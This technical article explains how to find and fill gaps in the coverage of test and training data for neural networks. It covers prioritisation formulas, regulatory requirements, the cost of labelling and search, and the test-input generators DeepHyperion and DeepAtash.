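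The system has to handle these inputs while the developer waits for the value to appear. The value occurs three times on average in 30,000 inputs, which is enough to be reasonably sure of seeing it at least once. If the system fails on half of those occurrences, the developer should expect one or two failures during the wait.

Real inputs are rarely independent, which can make the wait longer. Snow may appear in thousands of scenes in one week and in none for the next nine months, so 30,000 scenes from July provide no evidence about cyclists in snow. Adding vehicles in a colder region would help, but adding more in the same city wouldn't.

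If a value doesn't appear in 30,000 independent inputs, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 10,000 inputs. A system that handles ten million inputs a year could still encounter that value up to about 1,000 times a year.

### Which gaps to fill first

A search will usually turn up more gaps than a team can fill. One way to rank them is by expected harm:

priority = q × m × s

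Here q is the share of operational inputs that have the combination, m is the probability that the system misbehaves on such an input, and s is the average harm when it does. The developer has to estimate all three, and estimating s requires judging how bad different outcomes are.

For combinations with few tests, m should be a cautious estimate, so the following example uses the upper end of the Wilson interval at 95% confidence. The frequencies, test results and harm scores are invented:

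| Combination | Occurrences per million inputs | Failures in tests | Upper bound on m | Harm score s | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in rain at night | 2,000 | 1 of 12 | 35% | 100 | 70,000 |
| Car in snow at night | 10,000 | 9 of 88 | 18% | 20 | 36,000 |
| Cyclist in snow | 100 | 0 of 2 | 66% | 100 | 6,600 |

If the scores used the observed failure rates instead of the upper bounds, the car in snow at night would rank first and the cyclist in snow would score zero. The car in snow isn't a coverage gap, since the test set has 88 such scenes, but it still deserves more attention than the rarest gap on the list.

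The ranking also depends on where and when the developer measures q. If cyclists in snow are 100 times as common in a northern city in January as they are across the whole fleet over a year, the combination's priority there rises to 660,000. A developer who uses only the fleet average would rank it last.

The upper bound on m is 100% for every empty cell, but the actual value can differ a great deal between cells. Asudeh and colleagues removed each of two small groups from their training data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing group. It was 59% accurate on men whose race the records listed as "other" and 39% accurate on women in the same category. They attribute the difference to the men being more similar to the people who remained in the data. Even a few test inputs, where they exist, will therefore improve the ranking.

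In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues also give some features more weight than others, based on how strongly each feature inside the network affects the network's behaviour. This may help find errors, but the weights don't account for how often an error would occur in use or how much harm it would do.

### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

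Much of the dispute over coverage concerns measures taken inside the network, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that become active for at least one test input. Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Kuhn and colleagues report that organisations often set code coverage goals of 85% or 90%. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) write that safety standards for cars and aircraft mandate a code coverage metric, but that developers can't apply it directly to machine-learning models.

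The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. If no test executes a line of code, a fault in that line will probably stay hidden. In a neural network, every neuron computes an output for every input, and a neuron counts as covered once any input activates it, such as a car on a dry road. Neuron coverage could therefore reach 100% even if the test set contains no cyclists in snow.

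Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). As coverage rose, the tests detected fewer defects, and the inputs became less natural and more biased towards certain predicted classes. Alshareef and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and the number that the network misclassified.

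One response has been to replace the count of active neurons with a measure of how the outputs of whole layers are distributed, as Yuan, Pang and Wang do in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). They report that tests generated with this measure exposed more varied errors. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), coverage remains a central approach in the field, though the criteria now also extend to inputs and outputs.

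Cody and colleagues are wrong to claim that their experiment with rotated digits refutes Li and colleagues, because they measured features of the images and Li and colleagues studied neurons. Their correlation between coverage and accuracy also depends on which set of digits is checked for missing feature combinations. As accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90 degrees, the share of upright-digit combinations missing from the rotated digits rose from 4% to 28%. The share of rotated-digit combinations missing from the upright training digits, which measures a gap more directly, stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. At each angle, accuracy was lower on uncovered images than on covered ones, which is better evidence that feature coverage is useful.

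Even that evidence depends on the choice of features. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because loops and brightness hardly change when a digit rotates. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) tries to find better features by training a network to place inputs from different classes further apart.

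The hardest objection to answer is that coverage only accounts for the features developers measure. When Cody and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, about 88% of its errors were on images that counted as covered. Developers can add features or use a detector that doesn't need named ones, but they can't be sure they have found every gap.

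Infeasible cells are easier to deal with, because an expert can remove them from the calculation. But the expert may also remove cases that do occur. In one demonstration, Asudeh and colleagues excluded everyone under 20 who wasn't single, although some people marry at 18 or 19.

Filling the gaps may not help every model equally. In a pilot study with one dataset and several older machine-learning algorithms, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven coverage sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding data didn't always remove the effect. Low coverage of a feasible and common combination is therefore a good reason to test it, but high coverage alone is weak evidence that the system can be trusted.

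### What the law and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test sets of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Developers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

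These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 10 would not apply directly to the camera system in the example.

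ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual object. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through road tests, simulation and monitoring after release. An empty cell for cyclists in snow is a known scenario that still needs testing, but a situation that depends on a property the feature map has no axis for may be unknown until a car encounters it.

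Neither Article 10 nor ISO 21448 sets a minimum coverage percentage or number of examples per cell. Under ISO 21448, developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify how much testing they do. Under Article 10, what counts as "sufficiently representative" depends on the system's purpose.

A developer can derive a threshold from the tolerable failure rate. Suppose 100 in every million inputs show a cyclist in snow, and the camera system may fail on at most one of them. The misbehaviour probability in that cell must then be no more than 1%. To be 95% confident of this, the developer needs 299 independent tests without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The test set has two such scenes, and collecting the other 297 from operation would take about three million inputs.

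## Why do gaps call for new data and manual labels, and what do these cost?

A developer with too few examples in a cell can copy them or give them extra weight in training. In the invented table of digits, 80 copies of each of the seven thin digits with wide gaps would give their cell as much influence on the average loss as the fullest cell, but the network would still train on only seven distinct handwritten examples from that cell.

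Extra weight works in the same way. With a weight w_c for each cell, the training loss becomes

L = Σ w_c × (n_c / N) × L_c

where, as before, cell c holds n_c of the N examples and has an average loss of L_c. Setting w_c to 80 for the sparse cell has the same effect on the loss as making 80 copies. In an empty cell n_c is zero, so no weight makes any difference.

Copies in a test set make a network look more reliable than the evidence supports. If the network reads seven different digits correctly, its true failure rate in the cell could still be as high as 35% (Wilson interval, 95% confidence). With 560 copies of those digits, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0.7%, although the developer has tested nothing new. Showing rare examples more often during training can help, as the DynamiCS experiments found for rare concepts in captioned images, but only if the collection already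 holds enough different ones.

### Why operational inputs need people

After release, the digit reader may receive plenty of thin, broken digits, but they arrive without the right answers. Zohdinasab and colleagues write that developers have to collect new and varied inputs with the missing feature values and label them by hand. (A generated input may be able to inherit the label of its original, which is one attraction of generating inputs.)

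The system's own answers are a poor substitute for manual labels. Suppose the network classifies only half of the thin, broken digits correctly. If it labels 200 of them, about 100 labels will be wrong, and training on them will reinforce the errors. The correct labels add little, because the network already gives those answers. Testing the network against its own labels is also useless, because it would always score 100%.

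Keeping only the labels that the network is confident about removes many of the difficult digits and still keeps its confident mistakes. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo found that a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had a high chance of error even when its confidence was high.

Recorded driving partly avoids the need for manual labels, because the log records the driver's path and a network can learn to imitate it without anyone labelling the images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 segments of unusual driving from Waymo's logs. One recorded path is a weak test, however, because there may be several safe ways to avoid a falling scooter. Waymo therefore had experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments.

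### Two million inputs for 200 examples

Before anyone can label a rare case, someone has to find it. Suppose a developer wants 200 examples of a feature value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Without a way to narrow the search, people have to look through about two million inputs.

A filter, such as an image-recognition program, can reduce the manual work. Its recall is the share of the wanted inputs that it finds, and its precision is the share of the inputs it flags that really have the value. To obtain k examples of a value that occurs in a share p of inputs, the developer needs

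inputs to collect = k / (p × recall)

inputs to check by hand = k / precision

With a recall of 80% and a precision of 5%, the developer has to collect more inputs but check far fewer:

| Method | Inputs to collect | Manual checks | Time at one minute per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random screening | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 33,300 hours |
| Filter | 2,500,000 | 4,000 | 67 hours |

Even 5% precision requires a filter that wrongly flags only about 15 in every 10,000 ordinary inputs. The filter also doesn't shorten the wait, because at 1,000 forms a day the digit reader would still need almost seven years to receive 2.5 million. And the fifth of the rare inputs that the filter misses may differ from the rest. If it misses the faintest strokes, the 200 examples will fill the cell on the map without including any of them.

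Some cells don't need such a filter because software can measure the relevant features directly. For example, it can measure boldness and discontinuity to find the thin, broken digits in two million forms, so people only have to label the 200 it finds. For a cyclist in snow, by contrast, recognising the feature value is itself difficult.

At Waymo, Xu and colleagues used such a filter to find unusual driving in 6,391,012 miles of logs. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles (0.1%), and people kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,070 miles. The precision was six times that in the example, but the target was also much broader, covering eleven categories such as construction zones, cyclists and debris. These figures don't measure how much unusual driving the rules discarded. The rules relied on programs that detect and track objects, which may miss the unfamiliar objects that the search is meant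 to find.

### What labels cost

More detailed labels take more time and money to make. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* that drawing a box around an object takes seven seconds, or costs $0.036 through one of the cheapest annotation services. Tracing every object and surface in a street scene can take an hour and a half.

Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, quote a price of $0.87 per traced segment. Their road images typically have five to ten segments. If three workers trace each segment, an image costs about $13 to $26, and 200 images cost about $2,600 to $5,200. Drawing one box on each of 200 images would cost about $7. So for simple labels, most of the expense is in finding the examples.

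In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people manually inspect each of 423,798 driving images for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, such as wheelchairs, deer and fog. The work took eight months. Annotators spent over a minute on each image on average, or at least 7,000 hours in total, and each image had at least two reviews. Checking for a single feature value would be faster.

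Even this search found few examples of some classes. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50. At a rate of 50 in 344,966, a developer would need about 1.4 million images to collect 200 examples.

### When labellers miss rare cases

People are more likely to overlook something they seldom see. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show this prevalence effect, and so do people who label data. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. After practice, one group classified 12 blocks of 80 images in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. They knew this proportion but received no feedback during these blocks. On average, they missed 51.1%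 of the cancerous cells.

Collecting several opinions per image usually reduces errors, but here a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. If each labeller is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is lower than q whenever q is between 0 and 0.5. At q = 0.489, the students' average for cancerous cells, a vote of three raises the miss rate from 51.1% to about 51.6%, and a vote of seven raises it to about 52.4%. The calculation assumes independent labellers and equally difficult images, but it shows why paying for more votes may not help.

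In the screening example, only 200 of the 4,000 flagged inputs (5%) have the wanted value. If the people checking the inputs miss half of those, the developer gets only 100 examples. Trained workers may miss fewer than students, and a cyclist is easier to recognise than a cancerous cell.

Epping and colleagues also tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform. (Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind it.) Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers to give workers feedback, and made either 20% or 50% of these feedback images cancerous. They asked some workers for a yes or no and others for a probability. Using 50% cancerous feedback images and asking for probabilities each reduced misses.

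The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a formula fitted to images whose answers they knew:

ln( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = a + b × ln( p / (1 − p) )

p is the reported probability, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are the fitted constants. For example, if b is 1 and a is 1.1, a reported 25% becomes about 50%. The correction reduced errors further, and networks trained on the corrected labels performed better on new images. But balanced feedback and the correction both need some rare cases with known answers, and a developer with an empty cell has none.

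Labellers may also disagree about what counts as the rare value, as DeepHyperion's assessors did about the smoothness of digits. Embacher and colleagues tried to prevent such disagreements with precise definitions. For instance, their classes separate real deer from statues of deer, and their annotators labelled an object only if less than 90% of it was hidden.

### Which operational inputs to label

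If labels are expensive, a developer may want to use them on inputs that the system gets wrong. A random sample is good for estimating overall accuracy but contains few failures. A sample of suspected failures would contain more of them, but it would make the system look much worse than it is.

DeepEST, the method introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, is designed to serve both purposes. It selects unlabelled operational inputs one at a time for a person to label. After a random start, each selection has a 20% chance of being random. Otherwise, DeepEST favours suspicious inputs, which are those with low confidence, those whose internal representation is far from the training data, or both.

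To keep the accuracy estimate fair, DeepEST gives a failure less weight if it was more likely to select that input. At each step after the first, it estimates the failure rate as

z = (1/N) × (F + y/s)

Here N is the number of operational inputs, F is the number of failures found so far, y is 1 if the new input fails and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the probability that DeepEST would select it. With 10,000 inputs, a failure selected with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 1 to that step's estimate, while one selected with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.1. The final estimate averages these values over all steps.

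The researchers tested DeepEST on five networks with 200 labels and 30 repetitions each. "Combined" in the table means that DeepEST used both confidence and distance from the training data:

| Network's dataset and accuracy | Failures in 10,000 inputs | Found by random sampling | Found using confidence | Found using combined information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.05% | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
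| MNIST, 98.68% | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.59% | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.66% | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.48% | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

The researchers' main claim, that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods, holds only for the three most accurate networks. For the other two, the best version of DeepEST found two to three times as many as random sampling.

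Finding extra failures can make the accuracy estimate less precise. The version that used confidence estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling for all five networks, and its mean squared error was about seven times as large for the more accurate CIFAR-10 network. The combined version found fewer failures but was more precise than random sampling for three of the five networks. For the network with 99.05% accuracy, its mean squared error was about an eighth that of random sampling, which would need roughly 1,570 labels to match it.

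DeepEST therefore suits accurate networks, whose failures are rare. It doesn't target a chosen cell of the feature map, so 200 labeled examples may include no cyclist in snow. The experiments used benchmark test sets instead of operational data, so they don't show how well DeepEST works after a real shift in the data.

### Skipping ordinary images

Instead of looking for failures, a developer can leave out the images that the system probably handles well. Kim and colleagues tried this at Hyundai on a network that divides road images into lanes, vehicles, road markings and other regions. They measured how surprising each image was to the network, a quantity they call surprise adequacy:

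surprise = √( (a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ) )

For each pixel, a is the network's internal representation, and μ is the average representation for training pixels of the same class. S describes how much the values in these representations vary, individually and together. The formula measures the distance from a to μ, giving less weight to differences in directions where the representations vary more. An image's surprise for a class is the average of this distance over its pixels.

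Images that were more surprising tended to have worse results, with correlations from −0.46 for lanes to −0.72 for the road surface. The most surprising images included complicated shadows, several vehicles and bright headlights at night.

Kim and colleagues then simulated leaving the least surprising test images unlabelled and accepting the network's output as correct. They judged each output by its overlap with the human label, which is the area both cover divided by the area either covers. When they skipped half of the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 images would avoid labelling 5,000 of them and accept fewer than 250 bad outputs per class. A stricter overlap threshold would count more outputs as errors.

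The method reduces labeling for ordinary images, but unusual ones still need labels. The study also does not show that the method is safe for the rarest class, toll gate markers. Kim and colleagues left these out of the analysis because only 32 of the 2,186 test images contained any.

Surprising images were not clearly better training data either. The researchers added high-surprise, low-surprise or randomly chosen images to a training set of 16,750. With 1,675 extra images, the most surprising ones gave the best overlap for vehicle bodies, at 0.433, compared with 0.425 for random ones. With 5,025 extra images, the random ones did best, at 0.442 compared with 0.439. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

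### Active learning reaches a cell by chance

Active learning repeats the selection of inputs as the network improves. The developer trains a network on a few labelled inputs and uses it to choose which unlabelled inputs people should label next. The developer then retrains the network and repeats the process. Many versions choose the inputs with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

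Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i. H is 0.69 if the network gives two classes 50% each, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. A network that confidently classifies thin, broken 5s as 6s will therefore give them low entropy, so active learning will tend to leave them unlabelled.

Zohdinasab and colleagues object that active learning selects inputs by uncertainty or diversity and reaches a particular region of the feature map only by chance. Suppose a pool of a million inputs has 100 in the target cell, and the developer can label 1,000. A random selection would contain 0.1 of them on average. Even if active learning were 20 times as likely to choose inputs from that cell, it would find only about two.

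According to *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022), active learning usually needs fewer labels than random sampling, especially when some classes are rare. This is probably because it picks inputs near the boundary between classes, where the classes are more evenly mixed. But an input with a rare feature value may not be near a boundary. For example, an unusually thin digit can still clearly be a 1.

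The method used to choose which inputs to label also matters. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020) found that selection by entropy had a "catastrophic" effect on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. BALD, which favours inputs on which different versions of the network disagree, performed well.

Developers can also steer the selection towards rare cases. According to *SIMILAR* (2021), standard active learning may choose few images of rare classes, such as cyclists at night. Its method starts from a small set of rare examples and selects the unlabelled inputs that share the most information with them. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) looks for candidates among the closest neighbours of labelled inputs. On ImageNet, this found more examples of rare concepts than choosing from a random tenth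 of the data. Both methods can help with an underpopulated cell but not an empty one, because they need examples to start from.

### Searching by description

A text search needs no example images. A vision-language model converts a phrase such as "person in a wheelchair" and each image into lists of numbers, then ranks the images by how close their numbers are to the phrase's. Embacher and colleagues tested this on their 90 rare classes, and the best model achieved a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. Searching with five example images instead of text achieved only 8.31%.

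Another measure, R-precision, is easier to interpret. For a class that appears in 50 images, R-precision is the share of the top 50 results that are relevant. The best text search averaged 17.9%, or about nine of the 50. Precision and recall are equal at that cut-off, so the search also found an average of 17.9% of the relevant images. If these figures held for a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, collecting 200 examples would mean searching about 11 million inputs and manually checking about 1,100 of them. Checking further down the ranking would find more of the examples, but people would have to check more irrelevant images.

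The search often returned results that were related to the query but wrong, such as ambulances instead of medical staff, cars with an open boot instead of an open bonnet, or a dirty windscreen instead of fog. Further training on the manual labels raised one model's mean average precision from 9.14% to 12.06%, so improving the search also depended on manual labels.

Events are harder to find than objects, because a program has to follow movements over time. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) wrote 10,000 descriptions of events in 1,000 driving logs and found that ready-made vision-language models performed poorly at locating them. According to *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), two of the difficulties are that the wording has to be precise, since "passing" and "overtaking" can mean different things, and that tracking software sometimes loses an object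 or confuses it with another. AutoMine has a language model write a search program, run it on real logs, and correct it if the results look wrong.

Other systems first describe every scene and then search the descriptions. *OctoSense* (2026) uses a model to caption driving images at five-second intervals, adds the car's speed and turning, and matches the captions to a query. If a caption leaves out an animal at the roadside, a search for animals is unlikely to find that scene.

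*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) breaks each scene into elements and scores the rarity of each element e:

rarity(e) = ln( (N + α) / (n_e + α) )

Here N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a million images, an element that appears in 100 scores about 9.2, and one that appears in half scores 0.7. The score works for unusual objects but can miss unusual combinations. Cyclists and snow may each be common, so a cyclist in snow would get a low score even if the two rarely appear together. The model also invented objects, which the researchers had to remove from their final test set of 1,000 scenes.

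*nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, to rate driving clips from 1 to 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes how the car drives, for example by making it brake or swerve. Under that rule, a clip of a car driving past a ramp closure sign without slowing down could count as routine, even though Waymo had to recall its software for this kind of failure.

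### Labels from large models

Large models can also do the labelling, at very little cost. Griffin and colleagues, most of whom work for the data-software company Voxel51, used vision-language models to draw and label boxes in four image collections. At the service price of $0.036 per box, human labelling of all 3.4 million boxes would have cost $124,092. Renting the hardware for the fastest model cost $1.18.

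To compare the results with human labels, the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the model's boxes that match a human label, and recall is the share of human-labelled objects that the model found. The best F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.785 on a dataset with 20 common classes, 0.640 on one with 80 classes and 0.499 on driving images. It was 0.215 on LVIS, which has 1,203 classes, some of them rare, such as "eye dropper" and "car battery". If precision and recall were equal at that score, the model would miss nearly four in five objects, and nearly four in five of its boxes would match no human label.

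Besides rarity, the number of classes could also explain the drop, since LVIS has 60 times as many as the simplest collection. The models were also fairly small, with 35 to 172 million parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, a developer who saw only the score for common classes would expect far better labels than the models produced on LVIS.

For text, *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 did better than human annotators on four of five task types, at about a twentieth of the cost. Such averages can hide poor results on rare values. To limit such errors, the model can label only the inputs on which it has high confidence and people can label the rest, but its confidence estimates can be unreliable.

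Automatic labels can make a dataset appear to have gaps that it doesn't have. Embacher and colleagues point out that OpenAD, a driving dataset with automatically generated classes, lists "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" as separate classes. A developer who counted images per class would find several classes with few images instead of one with many.

Developers therefore need to check automatic labels separately for each rare value. A value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs would probably not appear in a random sample of 1,000 labels. If they instead manually check 59 of the inputs that the model labelled as having the value and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such labels are correct.

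That check doesn't measure how many examples the model missed. If the model misses a fifth of them, about one in 50,000 of the remaining inputs has the value. People would have to review about 150,000 of those inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed example, which would take 2,500 hours at a minute each.

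## Can test inputs be generated for sparse and empty cells?

A program can generate test inputs by altering existing ones, such as images of digits. Altering an image can take a fraction of a second, while collecting 200 natural examples of a rare feature value can take years. If the change is small, the original label should still be correct, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. A developer can have the program spread its inputs over the whole feature map or target one sparse or empty cell.

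### Filling the whole map

DeepHyperion fills its map with MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Mouret and Clune that looks for the best input in every cell instead of a single best input overall. Here "best" means closest to making the system misbehave. For a digit, DeepHyperion measures this by the margin

margin = p(correct digit) − highest p(any other digit)

where p is the probability that the network gives to each digit. If the network gives an image of a 5 a probability of 0.62 of being a 5 and 0.30 of being a 6, the margin is 0.32. If an altered version scores 0.41 and 0.52, the margin is −0.11. A negative margin means that the network misreads the digit. For a lane-keeping car, the margin is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and it turns negative when the car crosses the edge.

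The search starts from existing digits. It repeatedly alters a digit on the map and places the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a digit with a higher margin than the new one. Even a digit that the network classifies easily can therefore fill an empty cell, and altering it later may produce digits for cells further out.

To alter a handwritten digit, DeepHyperion traces its outline as smooth curves, shifts one of the points that define them, and redraws the digit at 28 by 28 pixels. Changing pixels at random would add specks without changing the handwriting. For roads, DeepHyperion shifts one of the points along the centre line.

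The original program chose at random which digit to alter. DeepHyperion-CS makes about half of its choices that way and otherwise favours digits with a high contribution score:

contribution score = altered versions that earned a place on the map / times chosen

Every digit starts with a score of 1. If its first altered version is added to the map and its second is not, its score falls to 0.5, and the program becomes less likely to choose it again.

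Zohdinasab and colleagues found that this change almost doubled coverage on the map of rotation and discontinuity. DeepHyperion-CS reached a large region at one end of the rotation axis that DeepHyperion had missed, and found many misread digits there. The blank cells on the earlier map therefore did not show that such digits were impossible. DeepHyperion-CS was still filling new cells when its one-hour run ended.

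In their later work on DeepTheia, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared the cells that the MNIST test set fills with those that DeepHyperion-CS fills in an hour, averaged over ten runs. Each map has 625 cells:

| Axes | Filled by the test set | Filled by DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 93 | 269 |
| Rotation and boldness | 217 | 289 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 88 | 279 |

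Coverage rose from 15% to 43% on the map of discontinuity and boldness (which the researchers call "moves" and "luminosity"). But DeepHyperion-CS made all its digits from 5s, so a newly filled cell shows only that a 5 can have those feature values. A developer with too few thin, broken 7s would have to run the search again from 7s.

Many of the new cells contained inputs that caused errors. With discontinuity and boldness as axes, DeepHyperion-CS found misread digits in an average of 101 cells that had no training digits. It also found them in 61 cells where the network had read every training digit correctly. With rotation and boldness, both figures were about 20. On the road maps, the program found failures in 11 or 12 cells that had no training roads.

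The finished map holds only one input per cell, too few to train or evaluate the system. A developer could also keep the inputs that the search replaced, but the search covers hundreds of cells, so few of those inputs will fall in the cell the developer is targeting.

### Aiming at one cell

DeepAtash focuses the search on a cell that the developer chooses. It looks for inputs that are close to that cell, close to making the system misbehave, and different from the inputs it has already found.

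It measures the distance to the target in cells. For each feature, it takes the gap between the input's value and the nearest edge of the target interval, divides it by the width of the interval, and rounds up. The total distance is

d = Σ ⌈ gapᵢ / widthᵢ ⌉

Suppose the target runs from 2 to 6 on the first feature and from 6 to 8 on the second, and an input measures 8 and 3. On the first feature the gap is 2 and the width is 4, which gives 0.5, rounded up to 1. On the second the gap is 3 and the width is 2, which gives 1.5, rounded up to 2. The input is 1 + 2 = 3 cells from the target. (A value exactly on the upper edge of an interval belongs to the next cell, so DeepAtash counts it as one cell away.)

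DeepAtash measures closeness to misbehaviour using the same margin as DeepHyperion. It measures how much an input differs from earlier finds by its distance to the most similar input in an archive of the best inputs so far. Zohdinasab and colleagues tried three ways of comparing digits: by their pixels, by the short lists of numbers an autoencoder makes from them, and by heatmaps showing which pixels contributed most to the network's output.

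A run on digits begins with 100 seeds, drawn from a pool of 800 test images of the digit 5. In each round, DeepAtash makes an altered copy of every digit by shifting a point on its outline. It replaces up to ten of the worst digits with new ones made from unused seeds, so the search doesn't get stuck among similar images. It then evaluates the old and new digits together, updates the archive, and keeps the best 100 for the next round.

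The three aims can conflict, so DeepAtash chooses the best 100 inputs with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for searches with several aims. One input dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A misread digit one cell from the target dominates a correctly read digit two cells away, provided it is at least as different from the earlier finds. But it doesn't dominate a correctly read digit inside the target, because that digit is closer to the target. NSGA-II keeps the inputs that no other input dominates, then the next best group, and so on until it has 100. If only part of a group fits, it keeps those whose scores differ most from the others' scores.

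The archive accepts inputs that are in the target cell or one cell away. It holds up to 81 digits, and once it is full, a new digit can enter only by replacing the worst one. DeepAtash compares the new digit with the worst one by distance to the target, then by margin, and then by how different each is from the rest of the archive. When the hour ends, DeepAtash discards every archived digit that the network classifies correctly.

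DeepAtash can also alter text. It replaces a word with a synonym, adds "and" and a synonym after an adjective, or repeats a sentence. Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a system that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, using the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs as features for the map. All the seeds were positive reviews.

### How often DeepAtash hits the target

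Zohdinasab and colleagues chose nine target cells for digits and nine for reviews. Six of each nine were sparse and three were empty. They ran DeepAtash for an hour on each target, ten times over, and gave DeepHyperion the same time, the same kind of seeds and the same ways of altering them. The difference in results should therefore come from the search itself. The table gives the average number of inputs per run that fell in the target cell and made the system fail:

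| Targets | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, six sparse cells | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Digits, three empty cells | 13.4 | 0 |
| Digits, all nine cells | 15.96 | 1.37 |
| Reviews, six sparse cells | 23.2 | 2.5 |
| Reviews, three empty cells | 12.1 | 0 |
| Reviews, all nine cells | 19.48 | 1.69 |

DeepAtash found nearly 12 times as many inputs as DeepHyperion overall, on both digits and reviews. However, DeepHyperion's zeros for the empty cells are weak evidence, because the researchers picked those cells from the ones that DeepHyperion's maps had left blank. Without the empty cells, DeepAtash's advantage drops to about eight times for digits and nine times for reviews. These figures may also be too high, since the researchers chose the sparse cells from those where DeepHyperion had produced fewer inputs than average.

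The researchers had no operational data, so they could not base any targets on an observed shift. All the empty target cells were next to filled ones. The experiment shows that DeepAtash can often fill empty cells next to those an earlier search had filled. It doesn't show that DeepAtash could fill a cell in the middle of a large empty region, or that users would ever send inputs like these.

Results varied widely between targets. DeepAtash averaged 46.8 misread digits per run in one sparse cell for discontinuity and boldness, but 1.2 in a sparse cell for discontinuity and rotation, where DeepHyperion averaged 2.4. A simpler version of DeepAtash, which selects digits only by their distance to the target, averaged 10.2 there. Over all nine digit targets, this simpler version hit the target about as often as the three-objective version but found fewer misread digits in the surrounding cells.

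Generating 200 misread digits would take about 12.5 hours of computing at 16 an hour, or a week at 1.2 an hour. Either is far quicker than waiting for natural examples, but the generated digits would all be variants of at most 800 handwritten 5s.

DeepAtash needs a separate run for each target, whereas one run of DeepHyperion adds inputs across the map. A developer with 12 sparse cells on the same map would need 12 hours to run DeepAtash for an hour on each. Twelve one-hour runs of DeepHyperion would produce about 16 failing inputs per cell at its average rate, roughly what DeepAtash finds in one hour. Focused search therefore makes most sense when a developer cares about only a few cells, or when the broader search never reaches the cells of interest.

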